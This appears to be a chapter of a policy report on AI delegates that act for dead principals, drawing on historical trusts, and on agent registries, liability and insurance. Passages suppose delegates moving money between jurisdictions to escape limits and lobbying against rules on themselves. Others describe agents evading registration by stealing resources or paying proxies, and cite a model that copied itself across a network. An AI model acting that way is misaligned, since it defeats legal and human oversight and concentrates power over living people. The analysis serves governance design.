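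The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960) sets out the Boston scheme. The managers were to lend the money at 5 per cent to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town. Franklin calculated that £1,000 would become £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the other £31,000 for a second century, when it would grow to £4,061,000. Franklin left £1,061,000 of that to the town and £3,000,000 to the state, but didn't tell them how to spend it, "not presuming to carry my Views farther".

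The fund soon ran short of craftsmen to lend to. Apprenticeships declined, and borrowers had trouble finding two citizens to guarantee their loans. Less than 6 per cent of Boston's fund was out on loan by 1836, and lending of this kind stopped altogether in 1886. The managers put most of the money with an insurance company instead. The fund grew by about 4.5 per cent a year, slightly less than Franklin had assumed, and at the start of 1894 it held $431,396, about a quarter below his forecast.

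The fund's managers also became a problem. Franklin had named Boston's selectmen, the town's governing board, and three clergymen to manage it. When Boston became a city in 1822, its aldermen took the selectmen's place. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, the state's highest court decided in 1903 that the aldermen had never inherited the power to manage the fund. The court had to appoint new managers, more than 80 years after the board of selectmen had ceased to exist.

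Part of the first century's money built a technical school. In 1958 the state legislature tried to end the trust early and give the school the remaining money. The court refused in 1960, because Franklin had also meant to make gifts to later generations, and the failure of the loans didn't defeat that purpose. The trust ran until 30 June 1991, when it held nearly $5 million. Nealon (1993) reported that the court ruled the money belonged to the city and the state. A later note on her article adds that the legislature then gave it to the school anyway.

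Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for mortgages in the last 50 years, and ended with $2,256,952. The mayor proposed spending it on a party. After public criticism, a court-appointed lawyer studied Benjamin Franklin's intentions, and a judge directed most of the money to high-school graduates entering trades, crafts and applied sciences.

The trustees in Boston and Philadelphia had the same instructions, but Boston gave priority to growth and Philadelphia to the borrowers. The historian Bruce Yenawine, whom DeLeon quotes, considered Philadelphia's choice closer to Franklin's wishes. His dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), compares the two funds' combined $6.5 million with the $36 million that Franklin had forecast.

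Even $6.5 million overstates the real growth. Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, reports a historian's rough estimate that the original £2,000 had the buying power of $1 million in 1990. But the managers had paid out about three quarters of each fund halfway through. If they had kept that money and earned the same returns, the total might have been around $26 million, which is still real growth of less than 2 per cent a year over two centuries.

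### Limits on the dead

English common law limited long trusts well before Thellusson. Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift is valid only if it must take effect, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A founder who picks a healthy baby as the measuring life might get 116 years, the baby's 95 plus 21. Thellusson's will complied because its trust ended with the deaths of people who were alive or in the womb when he died.

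From 1964, English founders could choose a fixed period of up to 80 years instead. A 2009 act set a single period of 125 years for new trusts and removed most restrictions on accumulating income. Scotland never had the rule, but the Scottish Law Commission notes that Scottish courts can strike down a trust's purposes if they are unintelligible, impracticable or unreasonable.

Some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the rule for trusts, so a trust there can hold a family's money indefinitely. These states have a commercial reason to do this, because trusts bring work to local banks and lawyers. The Scottish Law Commission quotes a similar argument from a report to a Jersey government minister, which urged changes to trust law to keep the island attractive to the finance industry. A limit in one place is therefore easy to escape if the money can move to another. An AI delegate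 could check every jurisdiction's rules daily and move the money when a legislature began to debate a limit.

Charitable trusts can usually last forever, but courts may alter them. Under a doctrine called cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"), a judge can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose if the original becomes impossible or, in many places, impracticable. A judge can't use the doctrine merely to improve on the founder's ideas. In the Land Trust Alliance's *Tinkham v. Town of Mattapoisett* (2018), a court refused to apply it to land given in 1968 because the original purpose was still achievable despite difficulties with access.

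### What an AI delegate changes

Thellusson's and Franklin's plans depended on people who died, disagreed, charged fees and lost interest. An AI delegate wouldn't need a successor when a town abolished its selectmen, as long as somebody or something kept paying for its computers. Even after forty years, it wouldn't forget to reinvest a quarter's rent. When the heirs sued, it could answer every filing within the hour at little cost, so litigation would be much less likely to wear the fortune down.

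A delegate could also interpret its instructions. Thellusson's trustees had to buy land whether or not it was a good investment. When the apprentices disappeared, a delegate working for Franklin might have noticed that young electricians had taken their place, and lent to them. This flexibility makes a delegate more useful than a rigid document, but also harder to stop. A rigid plan eventually stops fitting the world and a court steps in, but a court may never have a reason to stop a delegate that keeps adapting.

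Because the dead spend nothing, their delegates can reinvest everything. Suppose these delegates hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it, while everyone else's wealth grows at 1 per cent a year. After a century the first share has grown 131-fold, as in Franklin's forecast, and the other 99 per cent has grown 2.7-fold. The dead then control

(1 × 131.5) / (1 × 131.5 + 99 × 2.705) ≈ 0.33

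or about a third of all wealth. The table shows how the result depends on how long the delegates may keep accumulating.

| Years of accumulation | Share controlled for the dead |
|---|---|
| 21 (a period allowed by the 1800 act) | 2% |
| 60 (roughly Thellusson's trust) | 9% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 (Franklin's trusts) | 96% |

The dead's delegates would hold more than half of all wealth after about 118 years, which is within the current English limit of 125. But the example assumes a gap of four percentage points every year for a century, and neither Thellusson's trustees nor Franklin's came near that in real terms. If the delegates earned 3 per cent instead of 5, they would hold about 7 per cent of wealth after 100 years. Returns would also probably fall as one group of funds came to own much of the economy, and governments could tax the funds. However, the example includes no new deaths, and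 the share would grow faster if each generation left new delegates behind.

A delegate for a dead person speaks for a human, as the delegate argument requires, so a settlement among delegates would still reflect human wishes. But a third of the bargaining power would belong to the dead, who can't be hurt by the result or change their minds about it.

Intent alignment is also hard to define here, because a dead woman no longer wants anything. Her delegate can follow her last instructions literally or estimate what she would want if she could see how things had turned out. She could correct its estimates while she was alive, but after her death nobody has the authority to do so, and a mistaken idea of her character can guide its decisions for a century.

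### The wishes of the dead and the needs of the living

People make sacrifices for things they won't live to see. A woman may save for 30 years to leave her disabled son an income, and her savings are worth less to her if his relatives can divide them up the week after her funeral. In the Boston case, an assistant attorney general told Nealon that the ruling mattered because it would show donors that officials would carry out their wishes. If courts didn't enforce the wishes of the dead, fewer people would make such gifts.

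Instructions left by the dead can also protect people who haven't been born yet. In 1958 the legislature wanted to spend money that Franklin had meant for 1991, and a court stopped it by enforcing his codicil. A delegate instructed to keep a forest standing could likewise protect later residents. The wealth that a fund reinvests also finances other people's houses and factories, though they have to pay the fund for using them.

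The Scottish Law Commission, however, sees a moral problem in one generation tying up property that later ones will need in circumstances the first couldn't foresee. Franklin, who was careful and generous, didn't foresee the decline of apprenticeships. The owner's relatives may also be in need. John M'Culloch, a Scottish landowner, locked up his rents for 60 years to build an estate for his descendants. In 1752, a Scottish court struck down his settlements because his heirs would starve in the meantime.

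The Commission thought two of the older worries no longer applied. Trustees now have wide powers of investment, so long trusts needn't keep assets out of productive use. It also thought the fear behind the 1800 act, that huge landed estates would bring political power, was out of date. AI delegates would revive the worry about political power. Thellusson could only plead with Parliament in his will, but a delegate with a few billion euros could fund campaigns against any limit on delegates like itself.

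The two sides are easier to reconcile for small, specific wishes than for open-ended ones. An income for a disabled son ends when he dies and harms hardly anyone. An instruction to maximise a fortune forever is never fulfilled, and the delegate controls more of other people's choices the longer it obeys.

### Expiry, successors and heirs

The simplest remedy is for a delegate's authority to expire when its principal dies, as a human agent's does by law. This could be done with credentials that a living person has to renew. But an abrupt stop could do harm if the delegate was paying for the care of the principal's mother or was halfway through selling a house. A law could give the delegate 60 days to keep up essential payments and hand over its records, under the executor's orders.

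Expiry at death is also easy to get round. A completed transfer stands, as the nephew's did, so a dying man could have his delegate move everything into a perpetual trust. The trust would survive the delegate's expiry and could hire another AI with the same instructions. Lawmakers would also have to limit how long the trust could accumulate income.

Naming a successor keeps the delegate's knowledge in use. A woman who runs a nursery garden could leave both the business and its delegate to her daughter, who would become the new principal. The daughter must be free to change the delegate's instructions. If she can only enforce the ones her mother left, her mother is still in charge. The will should also specify what happens if the daughter dies or refuses, since Boston's trouble with the selectmen came from naming an office that later ceased to exist.

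Distributing a fortune to heirs is the surest way to end a dead person's control over it. The heirs own the property outright, instruct their own delegates, and will spend some of it. If a fortune passes to three children and each of them leaves a share to three more, nine people hold it after two generations. Those nine may still be much richer than everybody else, but they can change their minds about how the money is used. Distribution does little for charitable gifts, which have no natural heirs. For those, a court could review the purpose every 25 years, more strictly than Philadelphia's committee, which was to meet every decade or so to check that the fund still met Franklin's intentions.

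For private fortunes, distribution with a short winding-up period seems the best default, though the example of the daughter at the nursery shows when a successor is better. A family might still want to keep the delegate for advice. Leibo and colleagues describe a "generative ghost" (a term from Morris and Brubaker, 2024), an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries, messages and videos that shares her wisdom and helps settle family quarrels on her principles. If her grandchildren own the house, they can hear the ghost's advice and still sell the house, but if the ghost controls it, they need permission from an AI that will answer as it thinks she would have, for as long as the servers run.

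## Tying every agent to an accountable person: registries and liability laws

When an agent has no owner, or its owner has died, anyone it harms may have nobody to sue or ask to switch it off. Some researchers and governments want to prevent this by tying every agent to a person who must answer for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out one of the most detailed plans, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It combines a public register of AI systems with software that checks what each registered system is allowed to do.

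There is no evidence yet that it works. Blycha and colleagues were running simulations to compare it with existing controls but had no results to report. They also invite governments and companies to discuss commercial arrangements, so they have an interest in its success.

### A baker's agent

Suppose a baker wants an agent to order her flour and butter. Her company registers the agent, and the registrar links its entry to the company, perhaps using a national digital identity scheme to check who is behind it. A document called the Genesis Contract, which Blycha and colleagues compare to a birth certificate, records who owns the agent and how it was created. If ownership is unclear, or the agent is meant to act on its own behalf, the registrar must refuse to register it.

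A second document, the Agent Workforce Mandate, works much like an employment contract. It defines what the agent may do, whom it must ask when in doubt, and when it must be shut down. Software called the legal interlock checks each order against the mandate before the agent can place it. If the baker's mandate allows orders of up to €2,000, an order for €600 goes through and one for €5,000 goes to her for a decision. If her contract with the mill covers only flour and the agent tries to buy the mill's delivery van, the interlock blocks the purchase.

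The mill has an interlock too. The baker's agent shows the mill a credential, a digitally signed statement of the agent's authority, and the mill's software checks it against the register. The software can use a stored copy of the agent's entry, so the two can still trade when the register is offline.

If the baker dies and nobody tells the agent, its credential still expires after a set time. The mandate can also require the agent to call home, which means contacting its principal at intervals for instructions. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent that buys cinema tickets must call five times in every 24 hours, and buys nothing if nobody answers. Once the baker's agent has missed too many calls, or its credential has expired, it loses its authority. It may still be running on a rented computer, but the mill, the bank and every other business in the scheme will refuse to deal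 with it.

This protects people only if a living person has to answer the calls. If the baker had set up a program that replied "forty sacks" every morning, the agent could keep ordering flour for years after her death. Requiring her fingerprint on each call would prevent this, but she would have to answer every day, even on holiday.

Choosing how long a credential lasts also involves a compromise. When a principal withdraws an agent's authority, AULA notifies the businesses that deal with the agent, but a business that misses the message may go on trusting the credential until it expires. An agent that makes a trade every minute could make 1,440 more trades on a credential with a day left, but only 15 on one with 15 minutes left. If every credential lasted 15 minutes, though, the agent would have to renew its credential 96 times a day, and any network failure longer than 15 minutes would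 stop its work.

A principal who withdraws an agent's authority may still be liable for what the agent does next. Under the common law, if the mill reasonably believes that the agent still acts for the bakery and hasn't been told otherwise, the bakery may have to pay for the flour the agent orders. AULA would let the baker and the mill agree beforehand that a recorded withdrawal counts as notice. Legislation would probably have to settle the question for people who have no contract with the baker.

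If the agent hands part of its work to sub-agents, each gets a credential no wider than the agent's own. When the baker withdraws the first credential, the others stop working too. This prevents authority from growing as a task passes down a chain, but it doesn't preserve the meaning of the task. The tenth sub-agent in the chain could stay within its authority and still choose the cheapest care home instead of the one that takes dogs.

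### Other designs

Earlier proposals were less ambitious. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with an instance could then look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctioned. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues described extending the protocols websites already use for logins and access, so that a user could give an agent signed, limited permissions. A shop could then check that a particular customer had authorised a particular agent.

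*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company, the A-corp, through which agents would do business. Before lending to an ordinary company, a bank looks it up in a public register and contacts the people who run it. A national register of A-corps would record who owns each one and the public keys of its management, which let anyone check a digital signature without being able to forge it. An agent would sign its credential, and the other side could verify the signature in milliseconds.

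Governments have begun working on agent identity. Blycha and colleagues report that Estonia is testing ID codes for AI agents, that Singapore is considering a national register, and that the US standards agency NIST has begun work on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. A draft law in Vietnam would make software's electronic identity traceable to its owner. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a public database, but the database doesn't control what a system does once it is running, and most agents probably fall outside it.

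AULA mainly adds a check before each act. The ID that Chan and colleagues proposed would help the mill find the baker after her agent had bought the van, whereas the interlock is meant to stop the purchase. But somebody has to anticipate the problem when writing the rules. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that Kolt's agent, told to make $1 million, could keep to a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners while misleading its customers about prices. They would let another AI or a human judge such cases against a rule written in ordinary language, which brings back the difficulties of checking one AI with another and of finding time for human review.

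Researchers also disagree about who should build these systems. Kolt argues that governing agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure, and sees an opportunity for policymakers and the companies that build agents to create it. Blycha and colleagues want an independent registrar who owes duties to a court or regulator. They object to the companies owning or operating the infrastructure because the companies would be judging their own conduct.

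### Excuses that courts and legislatures reject

A register helps a victim only if the law makes the person named in it pay. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the baker's agent tells a café that a cake contains no nuts and a customer falls ill, the baker can't argue that the agent acted autonomously. She can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the agent's developer was more at fault.

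Courts had already been sceptical of this kind of excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity. In 2020 a Singapore court held a trading platform to its algorithm's trades, although no human had authorised or foreseen them individually.

These decisions leave open how developers and users should share the blame. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it is unclear when an agent's actions would bind the user or business that deployed it. It also warned that it might face claims for harm its agents caused, even if a customer had configured or supervised them. A register that names only the baker could make her the easiest person to blame even when the fault lay in the model. Blycha and colleagues argue that being recorded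 as a system's owner shouldn't by itself make someone responsible for parts she can't control. If that is right, victims will often need to know who made the model as well as who owns the agent.

Also in November, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. The case shows why it helps to have an identifiable defendant with money. But registration would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because agents don't present credentials when they break into a computer. Blycha and colleagues leave the prevention of break-ins to network security.

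### An owner who can't pay

Knowing whom to sue is less useful when that person has little money. Suppose an agent will earn its owner $1,000 and has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000

so nobody should run it. But if the owner has only $100,000, that is the most he can lose, and his expected liability is

0.001 × $100,000 = $100

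He expects to gain $900 by running the agent, while everyone else expects to lose $4,900. Lawyers call someone like him judgment-proof, because a judgment against him is worth much less than the damage.

A register makes victims more likely to find the owner, which matters most when he is rich. The table gives the owner's expected liability if victims find him one time in ten, as they might without a register, and if they always find him. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption.

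| Owner's wealth | Found one time in ten | Always found |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 | $100 |
| $2 million | $200 | $2,000 |
| $5 million or more | $500 | $5,000 |

Without a register, all three owners would run the agent, because each expects to lose less than the $1,000 it earns. With a register, the two richer owners would stop, but the poorest would keep running it.

A rich owner can also limit his liability by setting up a company with $100,000 in its account and registering the agent to it. His own fortune is then usually out of reach, and his expected liability falls back to $100. The register would still be accurate, since the company owns the agent.

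Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes a tiered register that deals with part of this problem. According to Blycha and colleagues, the highest tier requires a surety bond, under which a guarantor promises in advance to pay if the owner can't. In the example, the owner would need at least $900,000 at stake beyond his own $100,000 before his expected liability reached the agent's $1,000 profit. This assumes that the guarantor could recover the money from him or would make him put it up. Compensating the victims in full would take a $4.9 million bond.

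### What insurance adds

As with an ownerless agent, compulsory insurance would put the full expected harm, here $5,000, into the premium. It can also lead the owner to make the agent safer. Suppose a $200 safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the owner only $90 in expected liability, so he doesn't buy it. With insurance, it cuts his premium from $5,000 to $500, so he buys it and still makes $300 after paying for both.

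This requires the insurer to know that the safeguard works. Insurers have long records of house fires but very short ones of accidents caused by AI agents, and the models keep changing. Blycha and colleagues suggest that insurers could use AULA's record of each agent's actions to price the risk. But such a record would mostly contain ordinary purchases, and an insurer could watch thousands of agents for a year without seeing any of the disasters it insures against.

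Agents that share a model may also fail together. An insurer with 100,000 policies at $500 collects $50 million a year, enough to pay the ten $5 million claims it expects. If an update to a widely used model causes the same accident in one agent in a thousand, the insurer faces 100 claims worth $500 million, or ten years of premiums. It could limit how many agents running on the same model it covers, or buy cover from a larger insurer. For the worst accidents, governments might have to provide the cover.

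Mandatory bonds and insurance would also burden people whose delegates can do little harm. A cleaner's delegate that compares electricity prices and can spend €50 a month shouldn't need the same policy as an agent that manages a chemical warehouse. If it did, the cleaner couldn't afford a delegate. Regulators could base the requirement on an agent's powers, such as how much it can spend and what equipment it controls. Owners would then have a reason to give an agent no more power than it needs.

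### Names without control

Registration gives people someone to contact or sue, and it gives the named person a reason to take care if he has something to lose. It doesn't enable him to understand or steer the agent. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system raised unlawful debts against people on welfare. Everybody knew that the government was responsible, but the scheme still did widespread harm before it ended.

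The named person may be a company, and AULA accepts companies as owners. Blycha and colleagues argue that responsibility still leads back to humans, because people run companies. In their account of how a company learns to obey the law, "each of its acts is done by a human" who can lose a job or face a penalty. This stops being true when agents do the company's work. If agents set the prices, sign the contracts and draft the minutes for a director who approves them unread, the register will still link each agent to the company, but nobody there will be deciding what the agents do. The register would also accept the retired neighbour who is paid €50 a year for his signature.

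Legislators could require each agent to be tied to a named person as well as a company, but that may only produce somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

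Suppose a courier firm runs 400 agents that set its drivers' hours, and registers its night supervisor as the person responsible for all of them. Each agent sends her two doubtful decisions a night, so she has 800 to review in eight hours, or 36 seconds for each. One morning a driver falls asleep at the wheel after a shift she approved. The firm has a record showing her name, the time of the approval and what she approved.

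Blycha and colleagues present such records as an advantage, because an approval given by reflex can be traced to whoever gave it. But traceability doesn't give the supervisor more time to consider each decision. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would all have been traceable too. AULA allows a limit on how many decisions reach one person. Past that limit, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. A sensible limit would help the supervisor, but her employer would set it. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design can't ensure that people think carefully about what they approve.

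The law could hold responsible whoever decides how the work is organised. If a supervisor of 400 agents missed a mistake, an investigator would ask who assigned her that many, and the firm's directors would have to show that a person in her position could have caught it. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, goes some way in this direction. It is not legally binding, but it divides responsibility among people inside and outside the organisation that deploys an agent. This makes it harder for the firm to leave all the responsibility with the person who gave the final approval.

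### Agents outside the register

AULA has little power over an agent that never registers. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer without a registrar knowing. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines of a small network in four out of five trials, though the machines were designed to be trivial to break into. Such copies could have no owner in any useful sense, and there could be no single place to shut them all down.

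An unregistered agent still has to get computing power, money and data from somewhere. Businesses in the scheme would refuse to supply it, but it needs only one that doesn't check. If 90 per cent of computer-rental companies refuse unregistered agents, and an agent tries ten companies picked at random, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Even if 99 per cent refuse, the chance is still about 10 per cent. Checks therefore work best where there are few suppliers and regulators already watch them closely, as in banking. An agent could still evade those checks by stealing the resources or paying a human to register it.

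Some banks have begun to block outside agents from their customers' accounts because they can't tell what the customer has authorised or who will pay if something goes wrong. Registration could allow an ordinary customer's delegate to use her account. The delegate could show the bank that she had authorised it to pay her bills and nothing else, and she wouldn't have to give it her password.

National borders create another gap. Under AULA each country would keep its own register, which businesses abroad could check. Blycha and colleagues compare this with the registration of ships, which must sail under some country's flag. Shipowners have long chosen flags of convenience, from countries with low fees and light rules, and owners of agents could choose registers the same way. A country that wanted the fees might accept an owner's name without checking it.

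Other countries could refuse to recognise such a register. AULA makes this fairly easy, since a business can verify foreign entries only with a key from a source it trusts, such as an official list. But a refusal would also affect honest people. If a poor country couldn't afford a register that met foreign standards, a coffee grower there might find that no European buyer's agent would deal with hers.

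### Who can see the register, and who can remove an agent

AULA's public register contains no names, prices or contracts. Anyone can look up an agent and see that an identified person is accountable for it and that nobody has revoked it, but only the registrar knows who that person is. A business learns the name from the agent itself or from an existing contract with the owner.

A separate system, called the control plane, holds the fuller record. For each act that AULA governs, it receives the agent's identity, the rule that applied, the decision and the time. It doesn't normally receive the content of the transaction, but the pattern of records could still reveal a lot. If a man's delegate dealt with a cancer clinic on Monday, a life insurer on Tuesday and a solicitor on Wednesday, anyone who could link the records to those businesses could infer that he might be seriously ill without reading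 any messages. Blycha and colleagues want the operator to owe a duty of confidentiality to a court or regulator, which the parties couldn't waive by contract. Deleting records early would protect the man's privacy better, but it would also destroy evidence that a victim might need.

Revocation is a more serious power. Under AULA, a decision by a "binding authority", such as a court, can end an agent's authority. The registrar can also use the owner's identity to refuse new registrations by someone whose agents have been revoked. This is useful against a fraudster who would otherwise register a new agent every week, but a government that controlled the register could use the same power against a journalist or an opposition party. Businesses in the scheme would then automatically refuse their delegates once notified of the revocation.

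Independence from AI companies, which Blycha and colleagues insist on, wouldn't protect the journalist from the state. A right to appeal to an independent court before a revocation took effect would protect her, with an exception for agents that were doing serious damage at that moment. Even then, the rule could allow only that agent to be suspended and leave its owner free to register another. She would also need a way to use her bank and deal with officials without an agent while she waited for the hearing.
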